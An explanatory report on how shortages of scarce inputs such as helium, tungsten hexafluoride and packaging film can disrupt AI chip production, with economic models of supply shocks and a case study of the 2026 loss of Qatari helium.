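# Single-source inputs in AI hardware and the risk of war-driven compute shocks

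## What goes into an AI chip, and which inputs have few suppliers?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the enormous number of multiplications needed to train and run AI models. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design accelerators, and a contract manufacturer, usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes them in a fab, a factory that produces chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Fabs buy gases, chemicals, minerals and machines from a long chain of suppliers, and for some of these goods one firm or country provides most of the world's supply. A war, export ban or fire can therefore reduce AI chip production thousands of kilometres away. A compute shock is a sudden fall in the supply of new AI chips or in the usable part of installed compute, the AI chips already running in data centres.

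The McKinsey analysis *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America* reports that making a wafer's circuits takes more than 100 chemicals and materials, and that a lack of any one can delay or disrupt the whole process. Raw materials make up less than 5% of a fab's total costs.

### From sand to server

Chip production starts when refiners turn ordinary quartz into very pure silicon. Crystal growers melt the silicon at over 1,400 °C in a quartz crucible, dip in a seed crystal, and slowly draw out a single large crystal. The hot silicon dissolves a little of the crucible wall, and any metal in the wall passes into the crystal, where it can spoil the electrical behaviour of the finished chip. Crucibles therefore need much purer quartz than most deposits yield. Wafer makers then slice the crystal into discs, 300 millimetres across for advanced chips, and polish them.

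In the fab, each wafer goes through the same few operations dozens of times. Machines deposit a thin layer of material, print a pattern on it with light, carve the pattern into the layer and clean away the residue, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide on the Emerging Technology Observatory's website.

Many deposition steps use gases that react on the hot wafer and leave a solid film. One is tungsten hexafluoride. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce explains in *Potential Supply Disruptions of Tungsten Hexafluoride from Japan* (2026) that this gas reacts with hydrogen and leaves tungsten metal, which fills the tiny vertical holes that connect one layer of circuitry to another. The film also coats the chamber walls, and flakes from them would ruin later wafers. To clean the chamber, a plasma breaks apart nitrogen trifluoride, and the freed fluorine turns the deposits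 into gases that pumps can remove. Helium carries other gases into the chamber and draws heat from the back of the wafer.

In lithography, the printing step, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light strikes it, and a scanner projects a pattern onto it from a plate called a photomask. The photomask is made from a mask blank, an unpatterned plate of coated glass, and a defect in the blank can reappear on every chip printed from it. For the finest layers, the scanner uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds EUV scanners. These scanners are essential for leading-edge chips, which are made with the newest processes in volume production, such as TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes. Coarser layers on the same chip need only deep ultraviolet lasers, which run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon.

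Etching then cuts the pattern into the layer below. Fabs do most of the fine cutting with plasmas and use hydrogen fluoride, as a gas or dissolved in water, to strip away silicon dioxide. Chipmaking chemicals must be extremely pure. McKinsey says tungsten hexafluoride must be at least 99.9999% pure, which allows no more than one part of impurity per million. Limits for some other chemicals are in parts per trillion. A stray metal atom can make a transistor only a few dozen atoms wide leak current, and a bad batch may go unnoticed until it has been used on hundreds of wafers.

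An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. Memory makers produce their own wafers, thin the chips, run vertical connections through them and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging then joins the processor and several HBM stacks on a shared base, close enough to work as one part. The package sits on a substrate, a miniature circuit board with many copper layers. Build-up film insulates those layers from one another, and woven glass cloth in the core keeps the board from warping as it heats. The most widely used film comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese company. In *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, James (2026) puts the company's market share at over 95%. Finally, server makers mount the packages on boards with power supplies, cooling and optical links. This equipment uses gallium in power electronics and in some of the lasers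 that carry data between machines.

### How long the process takes

In early 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, said that fabrication takes about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and that packaging and testing take around six more. An advanced chip therefore takes 20 to 26 weeks. Building, testing and installing the server adds some weeks, so about half a year passes between a bare wafer and a working accelerator. HBM has its own production time, but much of it can overlap with the chip's.

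Production time affects when a shortage reaches data centres. Suppose an accelerator spends 17 weeks in the fab, six in packaging and four in server assembly, and nobody holds any stocks. If deliveries of bare wafers stop, the fab can still finish the wafers it has, so new accelerators keep arriving for 27 weeks. If the fab runs out of a gas that it needs for nearly every layer, work on those wafers stops too, and only chips that have already left the fab keep arriving, for about ten weeks. If build-up film runs out, deliveries can stop after little more than four weeks. In each case, the gap in deliveries lasts about as long as the interruption, but a loss early in the sequence takes months to show. In practice, stocks delay the effect further in all these cases.

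### Who supplies the inputs

An input's supply can be single-source, concentrated or geographically clustered, and the differences matter in a crisis. Writers on supply chains often blur them by using "single-source" for anything with few suppliers. Strictly, a single-source input is one that a buyer can get from only one qualified supplier or place. EUV scanners are the clearest example. A concentrated input has several suppliers, but a few firms or one country provide most of the supply. A geographically clustered input has plants or raw material that lie close together, however many companies own them, so one earthquake or government decision can affect them all.

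In the strict definition, a supplier is "qualified" once a fab has tested its material for use in production. Five firms may sell a gas of the right nominal purity, but a fab that has qualified only one of them has a single source until it qualifies another.

The supply of hydrogen fluoride depends heavily on China, even though fabs can buy the high-purity grade from companies in South Korea, Japan or Taiwan. *Hydrofluoric Acid Prices Climb as AI Chip Demand Outpaces a Strained Semiconductor* (Zafar, 2026) identifies Formosa Daikin, a Taiwanese-Japanese venture, as a dominant seller. These companies mainly purify hydrogen fluoride. According to McKinsey, the leading suppliers in all three places built their position on cheap anhydrous (water-free) hydrogen fluoride, and China produces more than 70% of the world's supply of both that chemical and fluorspar, the mineral it is made from. Buying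 from all three places would therefore protect a fab well against a fire at one purifier, but much less against a Chinese export ban.

Inputs have few suppliers for different reasons, which affect how easily production could start elsewhere. North America has the fluorspar and sulfuric acid needed to make hydrogen fluoride, so McKinsey treats the American shortage of the high-purity form as a matter of cost. Tungsten is harder to source elsewhere because China and Russia mine over 90% of it. For photoresists and polishing slurries, the obstacle is know-how.

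The table lists twelve inputs that often come up in discussions of chip supply. The helium and gallium figures come from the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2025). Figures marked as trade estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

| Input | Use | Main suppliers | Country | Share of supply | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Cools wafers, carries other gases | QatarEnergy, ExxonMobil | United States, Qatar | Qatar about a third (US Geological Survey) | 2024 |
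| Neon | Main gas in deep ultraviolet lasers | Ingas and Cryoin before the 2022 invasion | Ukraine, China | Ukraine roughly half of chip-grade neon (trade estimate) | Early 2022 |
| Photoresist | Records the printed pattern | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Japan | About 90% of advanced grades (trade estimate) | About 2021 |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Strips silicon dioxide | Purifiers such as Formosa Daikin | South Korea, Japan, Taiwan; raw material from China | China over 70% of the anhydrous form (McKinsey) | About 2024 |
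| Nitrogen trifluoride | Cleans deposition chambers | SK Specialty, Kanto Denka | South Korea, Japan | Kanto Denka the only Japanese maker (Gas Review's *Mitsui Chemicals withdraws from NF3 business after production halt at Shimonoseki Plant*) | From April 2026 |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Deposits tungsten connections | Peric, SK Specialty, Kanto Denka, Central Glass | China, South Korea, Japan | Chinese suppliers over 50% (TrendForce) | April 2026 |
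| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for growing silicon | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | United States | About 70% to 90% (trade estimates) | Early 2020s |
| EUV machines | Print the finest patterns | ASML | Netherlands | 100% (Lin) | About 2021 |
| Mask blanks | Base of the photomask | Hoya, AGC | Japan | Nearly all blanks for EUV (trade estimate) | Early 2020s |
| Build-up film | Insulates layers in the substrate | Ajinomoto | Japan | Over 95% (James) | August 2026 |
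| Glass cloth | Keeps the substrate flat | Nittobo | Japan | Most of the low-expansion grade (trade estimate) | 2025 |
| Gallium | Power electronics, lasers | Chinese alumina refiners | China | 99% of primary low-purity metal (US Geological Survey) | 2024 |

The dates of these figures matter because buyers change suppliers. The helium figure predates the 2026 war in the Gulf, and by July of that year Wang (2026) was describing a new dependence on American helium in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*.

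### Recent trouble with two fluorine gases

Japan's production of nitrogen trifluoride has shrunk for commercial reasons. Central Glass stopped making the gas at its Ube plant in 2018. In May 2025 Mitsui Chemicals (2025) announced that it would end production in March 2026, blaming foreign price competition and rising costs. Its plant could make 1,000 tonnes a year, according to Gas Review, a trade publication, and its exit left Kanto Denka Kogyo as the only Japanese maker. On 7 August 2025 a fire broke out at Kanto Denka's nitrogen trifluoride plant in Shibukawa (Chiang and Hsiao, *Fire at Kanto Denka Kogyo in Japan raises concerns over semiconductor supply*). The company's specialty gas sales still rose in the year to March 2026 because of larger volumes and higher prices, according to its results presentation, *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026). That total covers several gases, so it doesn't show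 how much nitrogen trifluoride customers went without.

The problems with tungsten hexafluoride supply began further upstream, with tungsten itself, and were more political. In February 2025 China began to require export licences for several tungsten products. Its relations with Japan soured that November after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. Customs data cited in TrendForce's *China’s Tungsten Carbide and Powder Exports to Japan Reportedly Drop to Zero* (2026) show no Chinese exports of tungsten powder or carbide to Japan from February to April 2026. China also exported less of the finished gas. SMM's *Tungsten Hexafluoride Exports Declined 38.9% YoY, January-February 2026* (2026) reports total exports of about 64 tonnes over those two months, with none going to Japan in February. South Korea's tungsten supply continued, according to Sinolytics' *Targeted cut*, but Korean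 chipmakers were still affected because they buy gas from Japan. In April the Korean trade outlet The Elec reported that Kanto Denka and Central Glass had warned Samsung and the smaller chipmaker DB HiTek of possible disruption, according to a June article by TrendForce (2026).

Reports of this kind can become exaggerated as they spread. Huxiu's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026) traces how reports of planned output cuts became reports of a permanent halt from 1 July, first in English-language trade media and then on Chinese social media. Sinolytics repeated the halt as fact. Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, wrote more carefully that the two firms could suspend production. Huxiu reports that Kanto Denka told investors it could still buy tungsten, also had recycled material and sources in other countries, and did not expect to become unable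 to produce.

Central Glass's position is less clear. 凤凰网's *日本半导体大厂受中国制裁停产重要材料 台积电：没影响我们* (21 July 2026) describes a shortage at the company and talk of a July stoppage. It also reports TSMC's reply that it expected no effect on its operations and was continuing to develop multiple sources. A week earlier, *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) found that the gas was still available despite the reports of Japanese exits.

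Ma gives a price of more than 1,700 yuan (about $250) per kilogram in June for tungsten hexafluoride of 99.999% purity, three times the price a year earlier. Ammonium paratungstate, a refined intermediate, rose from about $300 to $3,000 per metric ton unit between mid-2024 and mid-2026, according to ETTAC's *Recommendation on Tungsten* (2026), a paper from a committee that advises the US government on trade. A fab can afford the higher gas price. Even if tungsten hexafluoride made up a tenth of its materials bill, which is probably an overestimate, a tripling of the price would add only about 1% to total costs.

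Buyers would have found it much harder to replace Japanese tungsten hexafluoride than to pay more for it. 赵 estimates in *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%* that world output is 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year and that the two Japanese makers can together produce 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes, all of it high-purity. The obvious substitute supplier is Peric, China's largest producer. According to 诗与星空 in *日本六氟化钨断供危机*, it has a capacity of 2,000 tonnes and sold about 1,330 tonnes in 2025. On those figures, its spare capacity would have covered around a third of the Japanese output, and probably less by 2026, when its plants were already busy. Peric should add another 1,000 tonnes of capacity in 2027. The same article notes that Central Glass owns 49% of a Chinese joint venture that makes the gas, so that venture's output would be classified differently in a count by company than in a count by country.

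Chinese gas would also have to pass qualification. Bazilian and colleagues estimate that this takes 18 to 24 months. 赵 gives the same range for building new capacity and qualifying it, so qualification alone would take less time. Sources disagree about how much progress Chinese makers have made. TrendForce wrote in April that their products for the most advanced chips were still in validation. Two months later, Huxiu reported that leading Chinese producers were already supplying TSMC and the American memory maker Micron. Both could be true, since a fab may approve a gas for one process and not for another.

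Demand has meanwhile kept growing. In August, *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026) reported that prices for wafers, helium, tungsten hexafluoride and packaging materials were rising together, and attributed this to chip demand, the Middle East conflict and Chinese export controls. By September, according to *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026), new memory plants in South Korea, the United States and China were increasing demand for tungsten hexafluoride. Peric's expansion will add supply, but that supply will come from China, which restricted tungsten exports.

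## When does the loss of a supplier stop production?

How much production a fab loses when a supplier fails depends mainly on how far the fab can adjust and how long it has to do so. People who worry about chip supply often assume that a fab needs every one of its inputs, so losing a fifth of any of them cuts its output by a fifth. Those who don't worry often assume that a chipmaker spends so little on any single gas or chemical that it can outbid other buyers and keep producing. Each assumption is right in some circumstances.

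### When every input is essential

The first view assumes fixed proportions, which economists call Leontief production. Suppose each wafer requires a₁ units of input 1, a₂ units of input 2 and so on, and the fab has x₁, x₂ and so on in hand. The number of wafers it can make is then

Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)

where "min" picks out the smallest number in the brackets. A fab with enough silicon and photoresist for 1,000 wafers, but enough tungsten hexafluoride for only 800, makes 800. Prices don't appear in the formula, so a cheap input can hold back output as much as an expensive one.

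Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, apply this rule to whole chains of industries. In their short-run model, firms can't change suppliers, recipes or prices, and a supplier that runs short cuts every customer's delivery by the same percentage. Their example is a 5% loss of integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. The final goods that depend on circuits are worth around $5 trillion, so the short-run loss is about $250 billion. In the long run, the economy can put more resources into making circuits, and the loss shrinks to 5% of the circuit market, or $25 billion.

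### When chipmakers can outbid other buyers

The second view goes back at least to the economist Alfred Marshall. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), considers a strike by plasterers. If nobody can finish a house without them, a builder can offer them anything up to the price of the house minus the cost of everything else in it. Marshall gives four conditions under which a shortage can raise an input's price very steeply:

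- The input has no good substitute at a moderate price.
- Buyers of the final product would pay much more rather than go without.
- The input makes up only a small part of the product's cost.
- Other inputs become cheaper when production falls.

Many fab gases and chemicals meet the first and third conditions, and strong demand for AI chips helps to meet the second. Suppose, for illustration, that a finished wafer sells for $10,000 and its other inputs cost $4,000. The fab could then pay up to $6,000 for the gas that the wafer needs. If the gas normally costs $20 per wafer, the fab could bid 300 times the usual price, which few buyers in other industries could match.

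A high bid gets a buyer more material only if somebody else can give some up. Elliott and Jackson also model a medium run, in which prices adjust and a scarce input moves to its most valuable uses. They suggest that flexible prices would have shifted the chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic from cars to products such as cheap toys. But when an input goes into a single final product and every producer loses the same share of it, higher prices don't reduce the loss. A gas that only fabs use comes close to this case, because chipmakers would mostly be bidding against one another. Export bans and long-term contracts can also keep material from the highest bidder, and another industry's supply may not be pure enough for a fab.

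Helium, which has many users outside chipmaking, is a recent test case. About 30% of world supply has been cut off since the start of the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

### How a small input can cause a large loss

Economists have had much the same disagreement about whole economies. A theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 supports the more relaxed view. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write it as

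d log Y / d log Aᵢ = λᵢ

Here Y is the economy's total output, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. For example, if an industry with sales worth 2% of GDP becomes 1% less productive, total output falls by 0.02%. The theorem assumes competitive markets, in which all users value an extra unit of a good equally, at its price. Losing a little of the good therefore lowers the value of output by about what people were paying for that amount. By this reasoning, an input that takes a tiny share of spending hardly affects total output.

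Baqaee and Farhi's objection is that this holds only for small shocks. Walmart and the electricity industry each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so the theorem gives them equal importance, yet a large loss of electricity would do far more damage. When users can't easily replace an input, a shortage raises its price by a larger percentage than it cuts the quantity. The input's share of spending then grows as the shortage gets worse, and each further loss costs more than the last. A better approximation uses the average of the shares before and after the shock:

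Δ log Y ≈ ½ (λ before + λ after) × Δ log Aᵢ

In the oil crises of the 1970s, spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the oil supply fell 13% below trend. Hulten's theorem multiplies that loss by oil's initial share of GDP, which gives a 0.23% fall in world output. Using the average of the initial and final shares, 4.7%, corrects for the rise in spending and gives a 0.61% fall. As the scope for substitution approaches zero, the extreme represented by the fixed-proportions model, this correction grows without limit and the theorem becomes useless even for small shocks.

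The theorem also fails when suppliers disappear. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs rose by about 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers they lost, whereas under perfect competition they should not have risen.

How far output falls therefore depends heavily on whether substitution is impossible or only difficult. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) calculates the effect of a 20% cut in natural gas on a simplified German economy in which gas accounts for 1% of spending. It varies the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily producers replace one input with others. At an elasticity of zero, output falls by 20%. At 0.05, which is still very low, it falls by 2.7%, and at 1 by only 0.2%.

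Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted that losing Russian gas would reduce German output by 6% to 12%, while Moll, Schularick and their co-authors predicted 1% to 3%. Russia halted deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August 2022. Germans used about 20% less gas from July 2022 to March 2023 than in previous years, but GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022 and shrank by only 0.4% in the last quarter. Production in gas-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industry as a whole was hardly affected, partly because firms could import gas-intensive materials instead of making them.

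This is good evidence that not every shortage spreads through an economy undiminished, but it is weaker evidence about a fab. Moll and colleagues accept that engineers may be right that a single production process allows almost no substitution. Much of the flexibility comes from switching between processes, firms and countries. A fab is much closer to a single process, and if the whole world is short of leading-edge chips, nobody can import them from elsewhere. Still, a fab can often recycle a gas, waste less of it or reserve it for the most valuable chips. These changes take time, but stocks can keep the fab running in the meantime.

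### Survival time and recovery time

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a method, developed over three years with Ford, that compares recovery time with survival time. Recovery time is how long a supplier's site takes to return to full operation after a disruption. If a fab can qualify a replacement supplier sooner, that shorter time is the relevant figure. Survival time is the longest the buyer can keep producing without loss, given its stocks and other sources. A buyer loses no production if its survival time exceeds the supplier's recovery time. Neither figure requires an estimate of how likely the disruption is, which is useful for wars because nobody can estimate their likelihood well.

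Simchi-Levi and colleagues examined 4,534 Ford supplier sites. Losing any one of 2,773 of them would not have reduced Ford's vehicle production, while losing any one of 408 others would have had a very high impact. The profit at risk from losing a site was unrelated to how much Ford spent there. For example, a cheap sensor that Ford's buyers had paid little attention to was one of the serious exposures. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also warn that suppliers may be too optimistic about their own recovery times, so a buyer with a short survival time should question those estimates.

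The approach has produced at least one successful forecast. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) reports that Simchi-Levi used it in February 2020 to predict that the pandemic's effect on supply chains would peak in mid-March and force factories in the United States and Europe to slow down or close. News reports from the week of 16 March matched this prediction.

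Large stocks tie up money, and managers often try to shrink them. Simchi-Levi told Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, that a survival time of 60 weeks is far more than companies typically need. But 60 weeks, or about 14 months, might be too short for some chipmaking materials. Bazilian and colleagues estimate that qualifying a new source of tungsten hexafluoride takes 18 to 24 months.

### A worked example

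For a partial loss of supply, survival time is easy to calculate:

survival time = S / (L − R)

S is the stock, measured in days of normal use. L is the share of normal supply lost, and R is the share of normal use that the fab saves by recycling. If R is at least as large as L, the stock never runs out.

Suppose a hypothetical fab with 60 days of stock loses 40% of its supply. It draws the missing 40% from stock, which lasts 60/0.4 = 150 days. If recycling cuts the fab's need by 20%, it draws only 20% of normal use from stock each day, and the stock lasts 300 days. If a replacement takes 365 days to qualify, the fab with recycling still has no stock for the last 65 days. It then receives 60% of its normal supply but needs 80% for full production, so it runs at three quarters of normal output and loses about 16 days' worth of production.

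The table varies these assumptions and keeps the stock at 60 days and the recovery time at 365.

| Supply lost | Recycling begins | Survival time | Gap before recovery | Output during gap | Production lost, in normal days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | 150 days | 215 days | 60% | 86 |
| 40% | Day 100 | 200 days | 165 days | 75% | 41 |
| 40% | Day 1 | 300 days | 65 days | 75% | 16 |
| 100% | Day 1 | 75 days | 290 days | None | 290 |

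Recycling helps far more in a partial loss than in a total one. It keeps the fab running 150 days longer when the fab loses 40% of its supply, but only 15 days longer when it loses everything. Recycling also helps much less if it starts late, because the fab has used up two thirds of its stock by day 100.

The fab with recycling from day 1 could avoid any loss by outbidding other users for an extra 3.6% of its normal needs throughout the year. Without those purchases, it would lose about 16 days of production if qualification took a year, and about 62 days if it took 18 months.

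### What to check in each case

Seven facts largely determine whether the loss of a supplier becomes a stoppage:

- The share of supply lost. The fab's own share matters first, and it can differ greatly from the world figure. A country that provides a third of world supply may provide most of one fab's purchases and none of another's.
- Stocks and shelf life. Suppliers' warehouses and goods in transit count as well as the fab's own store. If a material keeps for six months, a fab can't usefully hold much more than six months' supply, which matters for photoresists.
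- Other users who can be outbid. Their material has to be pure enough, and they have to be free to sell it.
- Recycling. Equipment that already runs helps at once, while equipment still on order may arrive after the stock has gone.
- Substitutes. A different gas or process may work but spoil more chips.
- Qualification time. A fab that has already approved a second supplier can skip this wait, provided that the supplier has capacity to spare.
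- Whether several inputs fail together.

In the fixed-proportions model, losing 20% of each of two inputs cuts output by 20%, not 40%, because the same missing wafers would have used both. However, full production resumes only when both inputs have recovered, and recycling one doesn't raise output while the other is scarcer. Backup plans may also fail together because, as Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out, when a supplier stops delivering to several firms, they all turn to the same alternatives.

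A producer that needs more inputs is also more likely to lose at least one of them. Elliott and Jackson find that the expected loss rises in proportion to the number of inputs when each has a small chance of failing. If a fab used 100 essential materials and each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. In a war the failures wouldn't be independent, since one closed shipping route or export ban can cut off several materials at once.

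## What did the loss of Qatari helium in 2026 do to chipmaking?

From March 2026, Iranian attacks and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz kept Qatar's helium, roughly a third of the world's supply, off the market for months. Fabs have no good substitute for helium in some processes, but the large chipmakers kept producing and their profits barely suffered. They had stocks, recycling and other suppliers, and they could pay more than most other buyers. This fits Marshall's account of a small but essential input much better than the fixed-proportions model, although stocks already used can't cushion a further loss of supply.

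### What helium does in a fab

Cooling is the use of helium that fabs would find hardest to give up. In a plasma etcher, ions strike the wafer and heat it, and hot patches etch at a different rate from cool ones. The wafer lies on a chilled plate, but they touch only at scattered points, and the near-vacuum in the chamber carries almost no heat across the gaps. The machine therefore feeds a little helium behind the wafer. Helium atoms are light and fast, so the gas conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen. Hydrogen conducts slightly better but burns and reacts with other materials. Neon is inert, but it conducts only about a third as well as helium, and the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that it would cost far more.

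Fabs also use helium to find leaks. A technician pumps the air out of a chamber and sprays helium around the seals, while a detector on the pump line picks up any that gets in. Air contains only about five parts of helium per million, so even a tiny leak stands out. Fabs use helium in a third way, as a carrier gas that sweeps the vapour of a deposition chemical into the chamber without reacting with it. They have more alternatives to helium for these two uses. A dilute hydrogen mixture can reveal many leaks, and nitrogen or argon can carry some vapours, though fabs must qualify each change.

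### Why helium supply depends on natural gas

Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects with natural gas. Qatar's gas contains only about 0.04% helium, which would hardly be worth extracting on its own. But Qatar exports most of its gas as liquefied natural gas (LNG), which it makes by cooling the gas to about −162 °C. Methane liquefies at that temperature, while helium remains a gas until −269 °C, so the leftover gas has a much higher concentration of helium, which a separate plant can purify. This makes Qatari helium cheap, but helium production stops whenever LNG production does. A higher helium price can't restart it, because helium sales bring in far too little to justify running an LNG plant.

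Helium is hard to store. Suppliers ship it as a liquid in insulated containers, but heat leaks in and boils it, and after about six weeks the operator has to start venting gas. The containers are expensive and have to return to Qatar for refilling, so a closed strait can strand them too. Fabs can keep some helium as compressed gas, but storing large volumes for months requires an underground cavern in rock that hardly leaks. Large salt caverns for helium exist only in Texas, Germany and Russia, according to Petroni and Orru's Dow Jones report of 25 June 2026, *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*.

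### From the first strikes to December

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Accounts of the helium shortage give different starting dates over the next three weeks because they refer to different events. On 2 March, state-owned QatarEnergy stopped making LNG and associated products after attacks on its plants at Ras Laffan and Mesaieed, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). On 4 March it declared force majeure, a notice that events beyond its control prevented it from fulfilling contracts. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had almost stopped by then, according to Reuters' *Gas giant QatarEnergy throttles LNG supply by declaring force majeure* (2026), and Iran announced the same day that the strait was closed.

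The worst damage came later, on 18 and 19 March. Missiles hit two of QatarEnergy's 14 LNG production units (trains) and one of two units at Pearl, a Shell-operated plant that turns gas into liquid fuels and other products. S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026) put the lost LNG export capacity at 17%. The best starting date for the helium loss is 2 March, because production stopped then, more than two weeks before the missiles struck. From then on, Qatar needed both working plants and a safe sea route to supply its customers again.

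In June, Iran and the United States agreed to extend an April ceasefire for 60 days and signed a memorandum on ending the war. Qatar's undamaged plants could reach full output within a month, according to a source quoted in gCaptain's *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026). Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz shut again on 20 June over Israeli strikes in Lebanon, but four Qatari tankers entered it two days later, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). Qatar's prime minister said that normal LNG production would resume within a few weeks, according to Egypt Independent's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026).

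On 6 July an attack on the LNG tanker Al Rekayyat forced its crew to abandon ship, and the truce collapsed two days later. Tracking data showed no Qatar-linked LNG tankers passing through the strait in August, although some may have crossed with their transponders off. Visible crossings picked up in September, according to MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026), but QatarEnergy still extended force majeure into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026). The shipping disruption held up recovery even though the plants may well have been ready. The June forecasts illustrate Simchi-Levi and colleagues' warning that a supplier's estimate of its own recovery time can be far too short.

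By early December, Ras Laffan was loading about two LNG cargoes a day, roughly two-thirds of the pre-war rate and the most since the war began. On 7 December, a projectile set a Qatari LNG tanker on fire in the strait, according to gCaptain's *Qatari LNG Tanker Attack Threatens Recovery in Exports* (2026). LNG loadings are only a rough guide to helium exports, because helium needs its own purification plant and containers. In early November, when LNG exports were already recovering, Marketplace still described Qatar's helium as cut off.

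### How much of the loss will last?

The halt in March cut off all of Qatar's helium, but the missile damage affected only a small part of its capacity. In a statement published by The Peninsula, QatarEnergy put the lasting loss at 309.54 million cubic feet a year, about 14% of the country's helium exports. If Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, that is only about 5% of world supply. The statement also listed losses of naphtha and sulphur, which other chipmaking chemicals depend on.

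How long this loss will last depends on which plant it came from, and the statement doesn't make that clear. It gives the helium figure just after describing the damage at Pearl, and S&P Global attributes the loss to Pearl. If that is right, the helium should return soon. QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, said on 5 December that the company had finished mechanical repairs there and expected a restart within weeks (Varghese, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*, 2026). But Qatar extracts its helium mainly at LNG plants, and two trains out of 14 is also 14%, so the loss more probably came from the two LNG trains, which al-Kaabi expects to return between mid and late 2029. Reports of a recovery lasting years are correct about those trains, but they don't mean that a third of the world's helium will be missing for years.

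### Taiwan's exposure and the warnings in March

Taiwan's chipmakers were more exposed than any other major buyer. Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026) reports that they got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Rare gases also include neon and argon, but Qatar's exports in this category are mostly helium, so Qatar probably supplied at least as large a share of Taiwan's helium.

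In March, commentators predicted mass disruption to chip production, and spot prices for helium more than doubled early in the war. Taken literally, the fixed-proportions model supports the most alarming forecasts, because a fab that had lost 88% of its helium would lose 88% of its output once stocks ran out. But on 27 March Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, a chip industry research firm, argued that supply managers would resolve the problem with little effect on sales. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix also told Reuters there was "almost no chance" that it would be affected.

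### What happened to production

In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production ten weeks into the crisis. The table combines his account with those of Petroni and Orru, Marketplace and TSMC.

| Company | Helium supply | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Several suppliers, safety stocks, extensive recycling | Expected no near-term effect on operations |
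| Samsung | Reported limited stocks; has US sources and a recycling system | No sign of a shortage after ten weeks |
| SK Hynix | Said its stocks were sufficient, though Hutcheson describes them as limited | No sign of a shortage after ten weeks |
| Intel | Mostly US sources | Reported no problems |
| GlobalFoundries | Secured extra supplies early in 2026 | About half a percentage point of margin per quarter |
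| Infineon | Sources in several regions | Production unaffected |
| STMicroelectronics | No details given | No operational effect |
| Polar Semiconductor | Three suppliers, one of which restricted deliveries | None given |

Ten weeks is a short test, since stockpiles alone could have covered them. Companies also have a reason to reassure investors, so their financial results are better evidence than their forecasts. On 16 April, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said that prices for certain chemicals and gases would probably rise, but that it was too early to estimate the effect on profit. He also said that the government had secured LNG for Taiwan's power stations through at least May.

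Three months later TSMC reported a second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 67.7%, up from 66.2% in the first quarter. That was slightly above the 65.5% to 67.5% it had forecast in April. Revenue rose 12% to $40.2 billion. Helium is a tiny part of TSMC's costs, so a high margin alone is little evidence of what happened to its price. But the company attributed the increase in margin partly to fuller use of its fabs, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage that stopped machines.

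In the prepared remarks of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang no longer mentioned gas prices. He forecast that the margin would fall to between 65% and 67% in the third quarter, but attributed the drop to the rapid start-up of 2-nanometre production. TSMC expected revenue to grow another 12%, so by mid-July it evidently wasn't planning for a helium shortage.

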